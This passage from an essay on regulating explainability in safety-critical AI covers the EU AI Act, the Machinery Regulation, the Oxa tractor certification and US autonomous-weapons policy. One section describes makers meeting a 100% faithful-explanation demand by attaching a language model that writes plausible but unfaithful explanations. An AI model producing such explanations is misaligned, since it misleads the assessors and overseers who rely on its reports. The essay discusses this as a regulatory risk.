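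A cap on exposure avoids the problem of measuring rare events, which a cap on probability brings back. If the maker installs each update on ten tractors and waits a few weeks before updating the rest, an accident that would have killed 20 people might kill one. The regulator can check that the maker follows this rule without knowing anything about the network.

The objection also does not show that systems should be readable. People wrote the TCAS rule that prevented a reversal over Überlingen, and every aircraft with that version of the software had the same rule.

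### What an absolute demand can cost

An absolute demand for explanation can keep the more dangerous system in use. In the two-planner example, the readable planner causes three more collisions a year. If engineers needed eight years to make the opaque planner fully explainable, workers would suffer 24 extra collisions in the meantime. If the engineers never managed it, the extra collisions would continue for as long as the fleet ran.

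Defenders of the demand can reply that it gives makers a reason to develop readable designs such as CW-Net. The demand might require a fairly small sacrifice for planners, but for the detector it would probably mean giving up the technology.

The demand can also reward explanations that merely look right. A maker that honestly reports that 60% of its explanations are faithful would fail, while a competitor can report 100% by adding a language model that writes a plausible sentence for every decision. An assessor who reads the sentences and watches the tractors may be unable to tell faithful explanations from plausible ones because, as with AutoVLA, the text can match the movements without causing them.

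Any threshold that a maker cannot honestly reach creates this temptation, even in a graded scheme, but a threshold of 100% creates it for every maker of an opaque system. The tests available so far can expose some unfaithful explanations, but they cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful. No assessor can yet confirm, therefore, that the maker of an opaque component has met an absolute requirement for faithful explanation.

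### Fixed and qualified words in the AI Act

The AI Act applies its main technical requirements only to high-risk systems, and most of those requirements set a fixed duty but allow the level required to vary. The Act does not require complete explanations.

The article on transparency is the clearest example. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The article also requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency". The yard's owner, as a deployer, may be able to use the tractor properly after learning that it often misses people in heavy rain, even if nobody can explain why the detector's probability fell to 0.2.

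The same article always requires instructions for use, but it qualifies some of their contents. They must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs and, "where relevant", how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

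The Act requires every high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and providers must keep any logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months. A provider can therefore argue about how detailed the logs must be and whether to keep them for longer than six months, but the logging requirement itself is fixed.

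Similarly, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This phrase specifies the factors that make the requirement stricter, as a graded requirement should. The word "appropriate" on its own implies that the level varies but doesn't specify what it varies with. In the notation of the two-planner example, someone else has to supply both f and s.

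The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but sets no figure. The provider must verify the system by testing it against measures and probabilistic thresholds that the provider itself defined beforehand, and must declare in the instructions the level of accuracy achieved. Another article lets providers consider the system's intended purpose and the state of the art in meeting all these requirements.

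### How the requirements reach vehicles, aircraft and machinery

These articles do not apply directly to most of the machines in question. The Act lists European product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply to products under Section A alongside the relevant product law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, which include cars and aircraft, and lawmakers have to bring the requirements into the product laws for these.

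The European Union's 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. A driverless yard tractor that counts as machinery will therefore get its AI requirements from the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), that regulation becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

| Product | How the AI Act's requirements arrive | Date |
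|---|---|---|
| Cars and lorries | The Commission must take them into account when it writes certain vehicle rules | Duty applies from 27 July 2026 |
| Aircraft | The Commission must take them into account when it writes certain aviation rules | Duty applies from 27 July 2026 |
| Machinery | The Commission must add requirements that reflect them to the Machinery Regulation | New requirements apply by 2 August 2028 |

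A duty to "take into account" requirements is weaker than a duty to "reflect" them. The Commission could consider the Act's article on logs and decide that aircraft need something different, but for machinery it must ensure that the law includes the relevant requirements. The dates for cars and aircraft also apply to the Commission's duty, so a carmaker has nothing new to do until it writes a rule.

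The amendment added the duty to seven articles of the civil aviation law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the changes, points out that aviation keeps its existing authorities and certification procedures. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency can therefore continue to exclude machine learning from its highest assurance levels, although the AI Act contains no such exclusion.

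The amendment also lets member states allow makers of Section B products to test AI systems in real conditions, under a plan agreed with the national authority. The tractor's maker could use such a test to gather some of the evidence it cannot produce in a laboratory.

### Independent assessment and the Oxa tractor

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, removes some learned safety functions from the self-declaration system that Future Farming criticised. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess these functions before the machine can carry the CE mark.

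In December 2026, the British company Oxa announced one of the first certificates under the new rules. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the German testing company TÜV SÜD assessed a driverless terminal tractor's perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD describes the tractor as the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. The tractor is the first model to use Oxa's NexSys platform, according to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026).

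The certificate shows that an independent assessor will accept a learned safety function on a machine that can kill. Current aviation guidance would normally exclude such a function, but an aircraft, unlike a tractor, cannot stop when something goes wrong. Browning gives no detection rate or failure target, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the assessment was. The first certified tractors are on their way to a port in Dubai and have no record yet in European yards.

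Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, told Browning that makers can no longer self-declare machinery that relies on machine learning for safety. The regulation's wording is narrower, referring to safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A maker might argue that a network does not evolve if its weights are fixed before sale, which is the kind of argument about classes that critics of grading predict. If regulators accepted it, most learned detectors would not need the independent assessment.

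The regulation also requires that a supervisor be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine from a distance. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data on their safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. These machines must also, "where relevant", communicate to their operators what they are going to do and why. This is close to a duty to explain, but it covers only planned actions, not past ones.

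Some of the regulation's requirements sound impossible to satisfy but are less strict than their wording suggests, like the British duty to "take all measures necessary". For instance, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. But if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet such an objective, the regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible.

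### American policy on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets US policy on weapons that can select and engage targets. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them transparent feedback on the system's status. Every system must go through rigorous verification and realistic tests.

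The directive also adopts the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems be "traceable". This means that relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and that the methods, data sources and design documents must be open to audit. The principle mainly concerns development traceability, so an engineer could satisfy it with good documents about a network even if nobody can explain the network's individual decisions.

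Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A senior official can waive some of the directive's review requirements in cases of urgent military need, so even firm wording does not always create an absolute requirement.

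The policy is under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the latest version listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* is still from January 2023. Small Wars Journal (2026) says the update may relax the requirements on human judgment for non-lethal or lower-risk systems, which would grade those requirements more openly by what is at stake. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing and verifying high-security AI systems.

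### Which duties are absolute

The table classifies the duties by their wording. "Factor unstated" means the level can vary but the text does not specify what it should depend on.

| Source | Duty | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Log events automatically and keep the logs | Graded above a minimum |
| AI Act | Be transparent to deployers | Graded above a minimum |
| AI Act | Allow effective human oversight | Graded above a minimum |
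| AI Act | Be accurate | Graded by intended purpose, with no minimum figure |
| Machinery Regulation | Have an independent body assess learned safety functions | Absolute within the listed category |
| Machinery Regulation | Record safety-related decisions for a year | Absolute, subject to the state of the art |
| Machinery Regulation | Let a supervisor stop the machine remotely | Absolute, subject to the state of the art |
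| Machinery Regulation | Tell operators what the machine will do and why | Graded, factor unstated |
| US directive | Allow human judgment over force | Graded, factor unstated |
| US directive | Give operators an understandable interface | Absolute |
| US directive | Verify and test the system | Absolute duty to test, with no stated pass mark |
| US directive | Make AI traceable | Graded above a minimum |

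The absolute duties mostly concern records, controls and who does the checking. A maker can provide these for an opaque system as well as for a readable one. None of the duties requires a faithful explanation of every decision.

None of them gives an injured person a right to the reasons, either. The Machinery Regulation's decision records exist only so that a maker can show national authorities that its machine complies. Before the year ran out, the worker with the broken ankle would have to ask a court to order disclosure of the records.
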